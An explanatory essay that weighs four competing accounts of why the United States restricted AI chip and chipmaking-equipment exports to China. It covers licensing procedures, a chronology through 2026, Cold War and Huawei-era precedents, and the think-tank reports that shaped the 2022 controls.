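# Competing explanations of why the United States restricted AI chip exports to China

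## The chip controls and four explanations of them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions began as a Commerce Department rule under President Biden, expanded through several revisions, and have both tightened and loosened in President Trump's second term. The reasons for them are disputed, and four explanations recur. The race account holds that officials wanted to keep China from being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work, or to a comparable breakthrough. The containment account holds that they wanted to limit China's economic and technological rise as such. According to the defense account, the controls continue an old policy of keeping military technology, and the industry behind it, ahead of rivals. The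 momentum account attributes the controls less to any guiding aim than to agency routine, available legal tools, loophole-closing and political pressure.

### What an AI chip is

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies such as Nvidia first built to draw images. Training an AI model means feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Developers can split this arithmetic across many chips. A job that would take one chip a thousand years would take ten thousand chips about five weeks if the work were split perfectly.

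The chips in a training cluster must keep exchanging results, so they need fast links between them. They also need memory that can supply the processors with data quickly enough. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the Biden-era rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares ordinary memory, at 25 gigabytes a second, with stacked "high-bandwidth" memory, at 3.35 terabytes a second. A regulator can therefore restrict processing speed, links, memory, or the machines used to make any of this hardware. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this is less efficient.

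The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks military targets. Restricting AI chips is therefore consistent with all four explanations, and the choice of product alone is weak evidence of motive.

### Licenses and who decides on them

An export license is the government's permission for a sale abroad. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use goods, which are commercial goods with military uses. BIS can approve the application, deny it or send it back. Under a review policy called "presumption of denial," BIS is likely to deny it. Officials can loosen a control considerably by switching to "case-by-case review," which has no such presumption, while still requiring a license for every sale.

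BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may receive US technology only with a license. Its foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, so Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from selling to a Chinese customer.

Commerce shares licensing decisions with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which each make their own recommendation, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee chaired by Commerce, then to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a board of the four departments' secretaries, and finally to the president. The same four departments vote on the Entity List. Treasury, which runs financial sanctions, may be consulted but has no vote, according to BIS's *End-User Review Committee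 (ERC)*.

The National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy, has no vote in either process but has often led. The news magazine The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, reported that NSC staff under Biden turned their ideas into the plan and won the departments' support. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the NSC. Anyone explaining "the government's" motive has to specify whose motive they mean, and the answer has changed over time.

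### Chronology

Most of the dates up to September 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and from The Wire China.

- **2019:** BIS puts the Chinese telecom company Huawei on the Entity List.
- **May 2020:** BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad for Huawei.
- **December 2020:** BIS lists SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.
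- **August 2022:** The government tells Nvidia that it needs a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.
- **October 7, 2022:** BIS issues the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- **January 2023:** Japan and the Netherlands agree to restrict equipment sales as well.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall under the 2022 limits.
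- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and lists 140 more organizations.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration requires a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China.
- **May 2025:** It announces that it is dropping the Diffusion Rule, and it restricts chip-design software in reply to Chinese curbs on rare earths.
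- **July 2025:** It lifts the software restriction after China agrees to resume some rare-earth sales.
- **August 2025:** It clears H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
- **December 8, 2025:** Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy Nvidia's stronger H200, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff recounts in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.
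- **January 15, 2026:** BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves the H200 and its equivalents from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **May 31, 2026:** BIS restates that Chinese-owned firms outside China need licenses too, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.
- **November 19, 2026:** A rule on data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies takes effect, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

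### The four accounts

According to the race account, the United States restricted chip exports to secure a self-reinforcing lead in AI. AI good enough to do AI research could speed up the development of its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the country that got there first might stay ahead for good. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the winner will found a "hundred-year dynasty". If officials thought so in 2022, compute, the processing power used to train and run models, was the obvious thing to deny China, which depended on foreign suppliers for it. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, backed the January 2025 rule in TIME because "it matters a lot that the United States gets there before China". But he was giving a reason to support a rule, more than two years after the first one. Those who use the race account to explain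 what officials were doing are often critics of the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* presents the October 2022 controls as the defensive half of a policy that also helped US companies pursue AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, in an essay for The Wire China, write more cautiously that an AGI lead was "reportedly" part of the motive.

If the race account is right, new rules should come ahead of new chip generations or soon after experts move their AGI forecasts earlier. The rules should cover the hardware used to train the largest models, not the chips in cars and phones, and their thresholds should track what frontier training requires. Officials who think AGI is near should be unwilling to trade the controls away for anything, while those who think it is distant might well do so. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be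 right* (2026) makes that conditional argument for loosening the controls. Its premise that AI progress had plateaued is out of date, but the link it draws between AGI forecasts and willingness to sell chips is a useful test of the race account.

The containment account is based on how much of an economy depends on chips. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), three legal scholars, say US officials intended to choke off the chips behind China's military and surveillance systems "as well as its broader economy". Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the military explanation was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", and that the controls were really about ordinary consumer and business use of AI. Four people with knowledge of Biden's instructions recalled him saying "go for the jugular" about economic and technological competition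 with China generally, although former officials also remember him asking for narrow chip controls. Chinese officials make a similar charge of containment.

If this explanation is right, the timing of controls should follow China's industrial gains, whether or not those gains have any military use. Controls should spread to older chips and purely commercial firms, and thresholds should come down as Chinese industry catches up. Officials should relax controls only where a sale itself holds Chinese industry back, for instance by keeping its customers dependent on American chips. Trading a control for rare earths is economic leverage, which people often confuse with this explanation.

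BIS gave the defense account in October 2022. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary of the rule, the agency cited AI-enhanced warfare, human rights violations, China's defense modernization and military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian technology and companies serve the armed forces. This account doesn't depend on anyone believing in AGI. Military-civil fusion also helps explain why the controls are broad, because if any commercial data center may end up serving the military, a control on military buyers alone will let some chips through. BIS's earlier controls were narrower. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency waived license requirements for dual-use exports to Chinese military firms when the goods were for non-military uses. But Allen (2025) describes the October 2022 controls as the reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy, so a defender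 of this account has to explain why an old aim suddenly called for new means.

If the defense account is right, we would expect new rules to follow military developments or fresh intelligence, and to target supercomputing and buyers who may serve the armed forces. Thresholds would rise as technology advances, keeping China a set distance behind, as under the earlier "n minus 2" practice of selling it chip technology about two generations old. Officials would allow exports of obsolete chips and refuse to bargain over current ones.

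The momentum account explains the controls without a grand design, at least after the first rule. Agencies had a legal tool that they had already stretched to reach Huawei, and companies kept designing products to sit just under each limit. CSIS describes the 2023 and 2024 rules largely as fixes for gaps in earlier rules. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), from a think tank critical of broad controls, complains that under Biden "the yard kept getting bigger, and the fence kept getting taller", a play on the administration's promise of a "small yard, high fence". Voting rules also make it easier to add a name to the Entity List than to remove one. As BIS explained in a September 2025 rule, the committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. However, the list covers organizations, while BIS sets chip thresholds by regulation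 and can loosen them the same way. The account also doesn't fit the idea of a growing bureaucracy looking for work, since GAO counted 217 positions in the licensing and rule-writing arm of BIS in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Momentum explains the growth of the controls better than their origin, since CSIS regards the first rule as quite deliberate.

If momentum mainly drove the controls, new rules should follow newly found loopholes and public embarrassments. They should extend to items closely related to those already controlled, and their thresholds should drop just below the latest redesigned chip. Willingness to trade should depend on who is in charge.

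| Account | Timing | Targets | Thresholds | Willingness to trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Before new chip generations, or after AGI forecasts shorten | Chips, memory and data centers for the largest training runs | Follow the needs of frontier training | None while AGI seems near |
| Containment | After Chinese industrial gains | Spread to older chips and purely commercial firms | Fall as Chinese industry catches up | Only where sales keep China dependent |
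| Defense | After military developments or new intelligence | Supercomputing and buyers who may serve the military | Rise with technology, keeping a set lead | Obsolete chips only |
| Momentum | After loopholes and embarrassments | Whatever lies next to existing controls | Drop below the latest redesigned chip | Depends on who is in charge |

Many events fit more than one explanation. The 2023 ban on the A800 and H800 fits all four because the chips could train large models, they had military and commercial uses, and Nvidia had designed them around the previous limit.

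### Motive, rationale, effect and cause

Arguments about the controls often switch between four things, including an official's private reason, which is whatever moved that person, and the legal rationale, which is the ground that a statute allows. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority over dual-use exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. BIS would therefore have justified the rule in those terms whatever its drafters privately wanted.

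The effect of the controls is what followed them, whether or not Washington intended it. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, while the company's sales there almost tripled, according to The Wire China. Neither figure shows whether Washington meant to close the Chinese market or keep it open.

The cause of adoption is the reason a policy was adopted at a particular moment. Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022. That August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises had created an "enabling environment", but that the controls were not a direct response to them. The exercises may help explain the timing of the controls, but not their purpose.

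A coalition can also adopt one policy for several reasons. An NSC aide thinking about AGI, a Pentagon planner thinking about missiles and a member of Congress thinking about Chinese factories could all have supported the same rule. Even a single government can have mixed reasons. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan's controls aimed mainly at military AI, but also that Tokyo could not accept a conflict with Washington. In such cases there may be no single true motive, but researchers can still ask whose support the policy needed and whose concerns shaped details that the others would have left open. If the same rule would have come out on the same date without the people worried about AGI, the race account explains little, even if those people were sincere.

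### How to weigh the evidence

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. Officials would probably deny publicly that the controls are meant to contain China whether or not the denial were true. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a denial is 90 percent under every explanation. We revise the odds between two explanations by multiplying them by the ratio of these chances, which is 90 to 90, or 1, so a denial would leave the odds unchanged.

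Suppose an internal memo names an AGI lead as the main concern, and that the chance of such a memo is 60 percent if the race account is true and 10 percent if the defense account is true. The second figure is above zero because staff sometimes use whatever argument will persuade their superiors. The memo is six times as likely under the race account, so it multiplies the odds in that account's favor by 6. Someone who had thought the two accounts equally likely should now favor the race account by 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. Someone who had given it odds of 1 to 4, or 20 percent, should move to 6 to 4, or 60 percent. The odds can be multiplied again for further evidence only if that evidence is independent, so five articles that rely on the same former official count for little more than one.

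Internal papers written before a decision are the best evidence of motive, because officials wrote them for one another and not for Beijing, the courts or the press. Few such papers on the chip controls are public. Rule texts are the next best evidence. Their preambles mostly repeat the legal rationale, but the provisions on which chips and buyers are covered, and what exceptions apply, record choices that burdened someone. Those provisions also bear directly on the targets and thresholds in the table. Speeches show what officials wanted an audience to believe, and they deserve more weight when the statement was awkward to make.

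Later interviews can reveal private reasons that no document records, but the speaker's memory and interests affect the account. Several former officials told The Wire China that Tarun Chhabra, for example, was a key architect of the policy. He now heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. Outsiders' inferences are the weakest evidence of motive, though outsiders sometimes notice a pattern before anyone else does. The same witness can be an insider on one decision and an outsider on another. Ball knows the Trump administration's thinking in 2025 from the inside, but he is inferring why the Biden administration acted in 2022.

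## Earlier US technology controls, from the Cold War to Huawei

Under the defense account, the chip controls continued an old policy. The United States has restricted sales of computing technology to China for most of the time since 1949, usually for stated military reasons. But how strict the restrictions were varied widely, and for long periods Washington let China buy most of what it asked for.

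### CoCom and "n minus 2"

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed on export restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. They set it up in 1949 by informal agreement rather than by treaty, and its decisions had to be unanimous, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* points out that, of CoCom's 17 members, only the United States also controlled re-exports, the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another. The foreign direct product rule grew out of the same practice of controlling American technology abroad.

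After the Korean War, CoCom members treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union, a gap known as the "China differential." The historian Bingyi Gong traces its history in *Computers for China* (2025). Members dropped it in 1957, then introduced a narrower version at the end of the 1960s, covering 42 items, to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. In October 1968 the US delegation argued that computers could improve the yield of warheads and the accuracy of missiles, and that members should sell China none of the computers on CoCom's list. Japan and Britain, which were building computer industries, wanted looser rules. The United States relaxed its position after President Nixon's opening to China, and by March 1975 members had removed 41 of the 42 items from the special list, leaving only computers.

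This history fits the defense account, since members kept their controls on computers longest and the United States objected to selling them because of their potential use in weapons. But the Cold War controls were never purely military. In 1962 Congress amended the Export Control Act of 1949 to cover exports that would add to a hostile country's "military or economic potential," and it removed the economic part only in 1969. During those seven years, a rival's economic strength was a legal reason to refuse a sale. Cold War precedent alone therefore can't separate the defense account from the containment account.

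CoCom disbanded in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member a veto over another's sales, and in 2002 GAO found that the United States was the only one of its 33 members concerned about China buying chipmaking equipment. The "n minus 2" practice took hold in this looser period, with *n* standing for the newest generation of chip technology. In March 2001, the Commerce under secretary for export controls and a Pentagon official told GAO's auditors that the practice was to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations behind, or about three to four years. They acknowledged that it was unwritten. The Commerce, Defense and State Departments all replied to GAO's draft that this was not US policy, but Commerce also wrote in its detailed comments that it did limit certain exports to two generations behind.

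Officials also applied the practice loosely. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000 they reviewed license applications for nearly $1.6 billion of chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and denied about half a percent by value. China's lag had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less, and its best factories were one generation behind. They were still one generation behind when GAO looked again in 2008. The 2022 controls therefore replaced a habit of approving most sales and an unwritten goal of keeping China two generations behind, which had already failed.

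Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's NSC, has used this history to defend the controls. In a September 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that CoCom never aimed to keep the Soviets only two generations behind. He said this "n minus 2" approach came after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major enemy planning to fight it, and that officials who believe China is now such an enemy have to revisit it. If he is right, the 1990s were an exception, and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan was returning to the Cold War approach when he announced the aim of "as large of a lead as possible" in September 2022.

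GAO's figures give this some support, because the seven-to-ten-year gap of 1986 dates from CoCom's time, although China's poverty and isolation must account for much of it. But the historian Frank Cain, in *Computers and the Cold War*, describes how the United States in the 1970s let Britain sell its slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones. This limit looks rather like "n minus 2," though American officials accepted it to keep Britain in CoCom. From 1971 Washington was also courting China against Moscow, so the Soviet precedent doesn't really apply to China.

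Still, Chhabra can point to officials' changed view of China to explain why an old aim suddenly called for new means. But that change would explain containment equally well, since a government that saw China as an enemy would also have a reason to hold back its economy.

### Supercomputers and company takeovers

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for some of the Chinese company Inspur's supercomputer projects. Intel confirmed to The Register (2015) that it had applied and that Commerce had refused. In February 2015 BIS put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the university had used American processors to build the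 Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which officials believed served "nuclear explosive activities."

The 2015 restrictions on sales of Intel's Xeon processors are the closest precedent for the 2022 chip controls. They covered commercial products and arose from concern about very large amounts of computing. Commerce first notified a single company and then issued a public rule, as it would with Nvidia in August and October 2022. But the 2015 rule named only four Chinese institutions, and other Chinese customers could generally still order Xeons. Even the four were subject to case-by-case review, while the seven people and firms in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that BIS listed the same day faced a presumption of denial. The defense account predicts such narrow targeting, while the other three accounts have little bearing on it.

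Narrowly targeted controls also failed to stop some sales. The American company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales of chip-design tools to the same defense university between 2015 and 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. Cases like this support the defense account's explanation of why later controls were so broad.

A foreign buyer can also get technology by acquiring the company that owns it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of departments under Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers, and on its advice the president can block a deal under the Defense Production Act. In December 2016 President Obama stopped a Chinese fund from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chipmaking equipment, and Treasury cited the military uses of Aixtron's know-how. According to GAO's 2002 report, Commerce had refused in 1998 to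 let Emcore, a New Jersey firm, sell a deposition machine to a Chinese semiconductor institute, and the institute bought a similar one from Aixtron.

In September 2017 President Trump blocked a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon chip designer. The White House's reasons included the loss of intellectual property, the Chinese government's support for the deal and the US government's use of Lattice chips. Presidents of both parties were willing to stop Chinese buyers from acquiring chip technology, which is evidence of continuity. But the objection to Beijing's support concerned Chinese industrial policy as much as weapons.

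### Huawei

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces the Addition of Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd* (2019) cited a criminal indictment that accused the company of providing prohibited financial services to Iran and obstructing the investigation. This stated reason was unrelated to chips or AI. Later that month Trump said Huawei might be included in a trade deal with China, a kind of bargaining that the defense account does not predict.

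A year later BIS turned to the foreign direct product rule. *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the rule had until then covered a foreign-made product only if both the product and the American technology behind it were under national-security controls. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with certain American equipment. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that Huawei was getting around its listing through "an indigenization effort." That August BIS widened the rule again to stop Huawei from buying other companies' foreign-made chips, and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, most of them cloud-computing businesses. By then Ross was accusing Huawei of seeking advanced chips to serve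 the policy objectives of the Chinese Communist Party, according to the Commerce Department.

In fifteen months, the official complaint had shifted from Iranian banking to Chinese state policy. The momentum account explains this sequence well, because each rule closed a gap in the previous one. The word "indigenization" is harder to explain under the defense account, because a government concerned only with weapons has less reason to object to a phone company designing its own chips. But Ross did tie the complaint to national security, and American officials had long feared that China could spy through Huawei's networks.

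The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS reportedly approved licenses worth more than $100 billion for exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Approved sales don't always happen, but BIS is unlikely to have approved so many if it wanted to cripple the two companies.

### ASML's machines and SMIC

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but that American parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, the share that would have brought it under US rules. They lobbied the Dutch government instead, and it let the license lapse in 2019. Washington issued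 no rule of its own, so it never had to give a formal reason for opposing the sale.

In December 2020, BIS wrote the same restriction into US rules by adding SMIC to the Entity List. It cited military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry, according to the Commerce Department. BIS set a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below (smaller numbers denote newer generations of chip technology). The rule specifically named EUV technology, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70 entities to Entity List including many in China*. Applications to export other items to SMIC would be reviewed case by case.

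Commerce officials gave reporters two explanations for the listing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). One official cited "hard evidence" that SMIC's customers were using its chips to support the Chinese military. Another conceded that SMIC mostly made older chips and could not yet produce at 10 nanometers, and called the limit preemptive, a "forward-looking technology redline." The evidence about customers justified listing the company but did not explain why BIS drew the line at chips that SMIC could not make.

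That line was stricter than "n minus 2." The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometers in 2020, and the two generations before that were 7 and 10. Under "n minus 2," SMIC could have bought equipment for making 10-nanometer chips, but BIS refused to allow it. BIS also used a fixed number, so SMIC's permitted lag would grow with every new generation elsewhere. The first Trump administration had therefore given up the sliding scale for China's leading chipmaker almost two years before Sullivan's speech. This is the best evidence in the record that the 2022 policy had already begun. It also counts against the simple form of the defense account, under which thresholds should rise with technology. A fixed threshold fits only the version that Chhabra later argued for.

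### Estevez and "technological overmatch"

Alan Estevez ran BIS when it issued the October 2022 rule. He had spent most of his career at the Pentagon, much of it buying weapons and equipment. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, he said that AI would drive future military operations through autonomy, faster command and better logistics, and that the controls were meant to sustain the American advantage. He saw having the world's best chips as essentially like having better radar. He compared the controls to "technological overmatch," the Pentagon doctrine that US forces should always have better equipment than the enemy, so that they never go into a fair fight.

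He described the first Trump administration as "on that same path," citing the controls on Huawei and the campaign against EUV sales, which he credited to Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser. Nazak Nikakhtar, who oversaw export controls at Commerce under Trump, agrees about the purpose. In GZERO's *The US, China, and chips*, she dated the focus on AI to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which called for controls on emerging technologies. She said China was using AI to repress its people and strengthen its army. Officials from rival administrations have little partisan reason to give the same account, so their agreement makes it somewhat more credible. But both were speaking after the fact, and each was defending a policy they had helped run.

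Some of Estevez's account is more specific than a general appeal to defense. He recalled that BIS worked through a checklist before each major control, and that the aim listed in this case was to slow the development of AI for military use in China. He also said that a control loses its point once China can make something as good. That reasoning fits an effort to keep a military lead, whereas an agency acting from habit would be more likely to leave the control in place.

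But overmatch is a loose guide to which goods to restrict. A radar is military equipment, while most AI chips go to companies that run search engines, shops and chatbots. If overmatch covers anything that might improve an army, it could justify restricting most of a modern economy, and then the defense and containment accounts predict the same rules. Estevez himself drew on both. Asked whether it would be better to keep China dependent on American technology, he argued from industrial competition, saying that Beijing's habit was to learn a technology, undercut the market and end up owning it.

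### The CHIPS Act

Two months before the October rule, Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in the United States. Companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, so the subsidy terms reinforced the export controls. Estevez linked the two policies when he told The Wire China that controls only slow a rival down and that the United States has to keep advancing its own technology.

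Kei Koizumi, a White House science official who helped design the act, told The Wire China that the debate over it was the first time in his 30 years in Washington that people had openly discussed civilian industrial policy. He gave both security and industrial motives without choosing between them, calling domestic production of leading-edge chips a "national security imperative" and describing high-value chips as an important part of a nation's industrial portfolio.

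The CHIPS Act counts most against the explanation that the export controls were purely about winning a race in AI. New factories take years to build, and Congress reserved $2 billion for older types of chips, like those in cars and weapons, which do nothing for frontier AI. The act fits the defense and containment explanations about equally well. It is limited evidence about the controls, though, because a small group in the executive branch wrote them, while Congress passed the act with votes from members who wanted factories in their states.

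### Old tools and new aims

Officials had already used nearly every legal instrument that the October 2022 rule would need. They had sent a license notice to a single chip company, put supercomputing centers on the Entity List, extended the foreign direct product rule to factories abroad, and denied one Chinese chipmaker advanced equipment. The military reasons were older still, and resembled those of the American delegates in 1968.

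The 2022 rule was new in three ways, although each had some precedent. First, it covered all of China, whereas BIS under Trump had worked mostly company by company. Douglas Fuller, a scholar of China's chip industry, describes a shift from targeting particular firms to targeting every Chinese firm's attempts at advanced chipmaking. Some chip technologies already required a license for all of China. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that the government approved most of those applications, whereas under the 2022 rule it intended to refuse them.

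The rule also restricted sales of commercial AI chips to ordinary commercial customers, whereas the 2015 case involved a few supercomputers suspected of a role in nuclear weapons work. It was meant to give the United States the largest possible lead. Fuller describes China as previously one to two generations behind and says the stated aim of the 2022 policy was to keep it further back. The earlier 10-nanometer limit on SMIC was a step in this direction, but it applied to only one company.

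We can infer little about aims from the continuity of tools. BIS can act only through its existing tools, so it would have used them under any of the four accounts. Before 2022, officials had already used the Entity List against suspected nuclear weapons research, alleged sanctions violations and military-civil fusion, all within six years. Estevez claimed only "a continuity of action" between Trump and Biden, though he may not have meant to distinguish action from aims.

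The precedents do more to explain the restrictions on chipmaking equipment than the ban on AI chips. The United States had continuously controlled equipment sales to China, from "n minus 2" through the restrictions on EUV and SMIC, and the controls grew stricter as officials came to see China as a military rival. AI chips had no such continuous history of controls. Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020, the same month that BIS rewrote its rules to cut off Huawei, and officials let Nvidia sell the chip to most Chinese customers for more than two years. Officials had already cited military-civil fusion against SMIC in December 2020, so it cannot be the whole reason for the later ban on AI chips.

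Chhabra suggested in the ChinaTalk interview that the concern had changed by 2022, when a big focus was the development of language models. He said that nuclear modeling and weapons design were simply "the easiest thing for people to understand." Those uses were real, he added, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. This is an awkward admission from an architect of the policy, since it means the 2015 justification survived partly because it was easy to explain. Officials who worried about language models may have been thinking of the autonomy and logistics that Estevez described, or of AGI.

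## From think-tank reports to a White House plan, 2019 to 2022

Several of the officials who planned the chip controls had published their views on chips and China before entering government. Their papers predate the policy and the AI boom, so they are a good place to look for early signs of a race to AGI. Most of the planners came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in January 2019, or from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to study how AI could strengthen national security. Gregory Allen told reporters for The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

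Jason Matheny led CSET, and Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote for it. Chris McGuire led research at the Commission. By 2021 all five were working for Biden. They had instructions as early as the transition to start on export controls for chipmaking equipment. Two people familiar with the matter recalled that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule against Russia, as it was planning to do against China. Officials had therefore chosen one of the policy's main tools almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Excitement over ChatGPT can't have produced the plan, though it may have changed how officials remember it.

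### What the papers argued

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) based their argument on the market for chipmaking equipment. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan controlled more than 90 percent of it, while China produced about 2 percent of the world's supply. If the three governments refused to sell, China would find it nearly impossible to build or maintain advanced chip factories and would have to keep importing the best chips from democracies, which could then refuse to supply its military and surveillance agencies. Khan and Flynn treated AI as one of several uses of advanced chips, alongside 5G, autonomous drones, and supercomputers for designing hypersonic and nuclear weapons. They did not mention AGI or describe a race toward a single breakthrough.

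They were equally open about economic rivalry. They noted that state support equaled more than 40 percent of SMIC's revenue, compared with roughly 1 to 3 percent at Intel, TSMC and Samsung. Export controls, they argued, would counter those subsidies and move factories to democracies. They estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent if measured by transistors produced.

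Khan and Flynn also wanted governments to deny China lithography machines able to make chips at 45 nanometers or below, a range that included chips mass-produced since 2007. They expected Chinese factories at that level to face closure as their imported machines wore out. BIS's 10-nanometer limit on SMIC that December was far milder. Khan and Flynn justified their plan on security grounds, but it relied on shrinking a Chinese industry, including its older products. That makes the paper better evidence for the containment account than for the race account.

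However, they wanted democracies to keep selling finished chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes. A ban would send Chinese customers to Chinese factories, so they suggested in a note that chip controls might be inadvisable until equipment controls had limited China's capacity. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* also aims to keep China dependent on imports of advanced chips, including those that run AI, which requires that someone be willing to sell them to China.

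Chhabra co-wrote *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a broader report on AI and alliances that proposes ten joint projects for the United States and its allies. One, headed "Exploit hardware chokepoints," calls for coordinated export controls to make China more likely to stay dependent on imported AI chips. The main worry in the report's opening pages is digital authoritarianism, the use of AI for surveillance and censorship and the sale of such systems abroad. The report also discusses military uses, such as intelligence analysis, logistics and early warning of attack. Neither the executive summary nor the introduction mentions AGI.

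The Commission's 2021 report, which ran to 750 pages, recommended export controls on China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it also called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the military and commercial AI providers. These recommendations fit the defense account best. McGuire told The Wire China that analysts had "realized we had a chokepoint," and that the Trump administration's actions had shown that the government had the legal tools to use it. His recollection gives some support to the momentum account, even as an explanation of the policy's origin, because it begins with the means the government already had. But it doesn't explain what he and his colleagues wanted to achieve with them.

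The absence of AGI from these arguments is weaker evidence than it may seem that the writers weren't worried about it. A think-tank paper is advocacy, and in 2020 a writer who worried about AGI might have left it out so that officials would take the rest seriously. If, for illustration, worried writers would omit AGI 60 percent of the time and others would omit it 95 percent of the time, the omission would lower the probability that a writer was worried from 50 percent to about 39 percent.

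### From equipment to AI chips

The planners' instructions during the transition concerned chipmaking equipment. The Wire China calls the coverage of AI chips a "critical extension" of the plan. Equipment controls alone would have done little to slow Chinese AI in the near term, because Chinese companies could have kept buying Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. By adding AI chips to the controls, the planners chose to slow Chinese AI directly.

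The controls also blocked the commercial sales that Khan and Flynn had wanted to keep, even though Khan helped design the controls. His position may have changed less than it seems, because a chip ban sends fewer customers to Chinese factories if those factories can't buy the machines to make substitutes. But he and Flynn had suggested waiting to restrict chips until equipment controls had worked, and the government did not wait.

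The race account attributes the hurry to expectations of rapid AI progress. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, and researchers alarmed by the company's pace left to found Anthropic. Anyone who concluded that AI would soon become much more powerful, and that progress depended on compute, would no longer want to sell China AI chips while waiting for its factories to decline.

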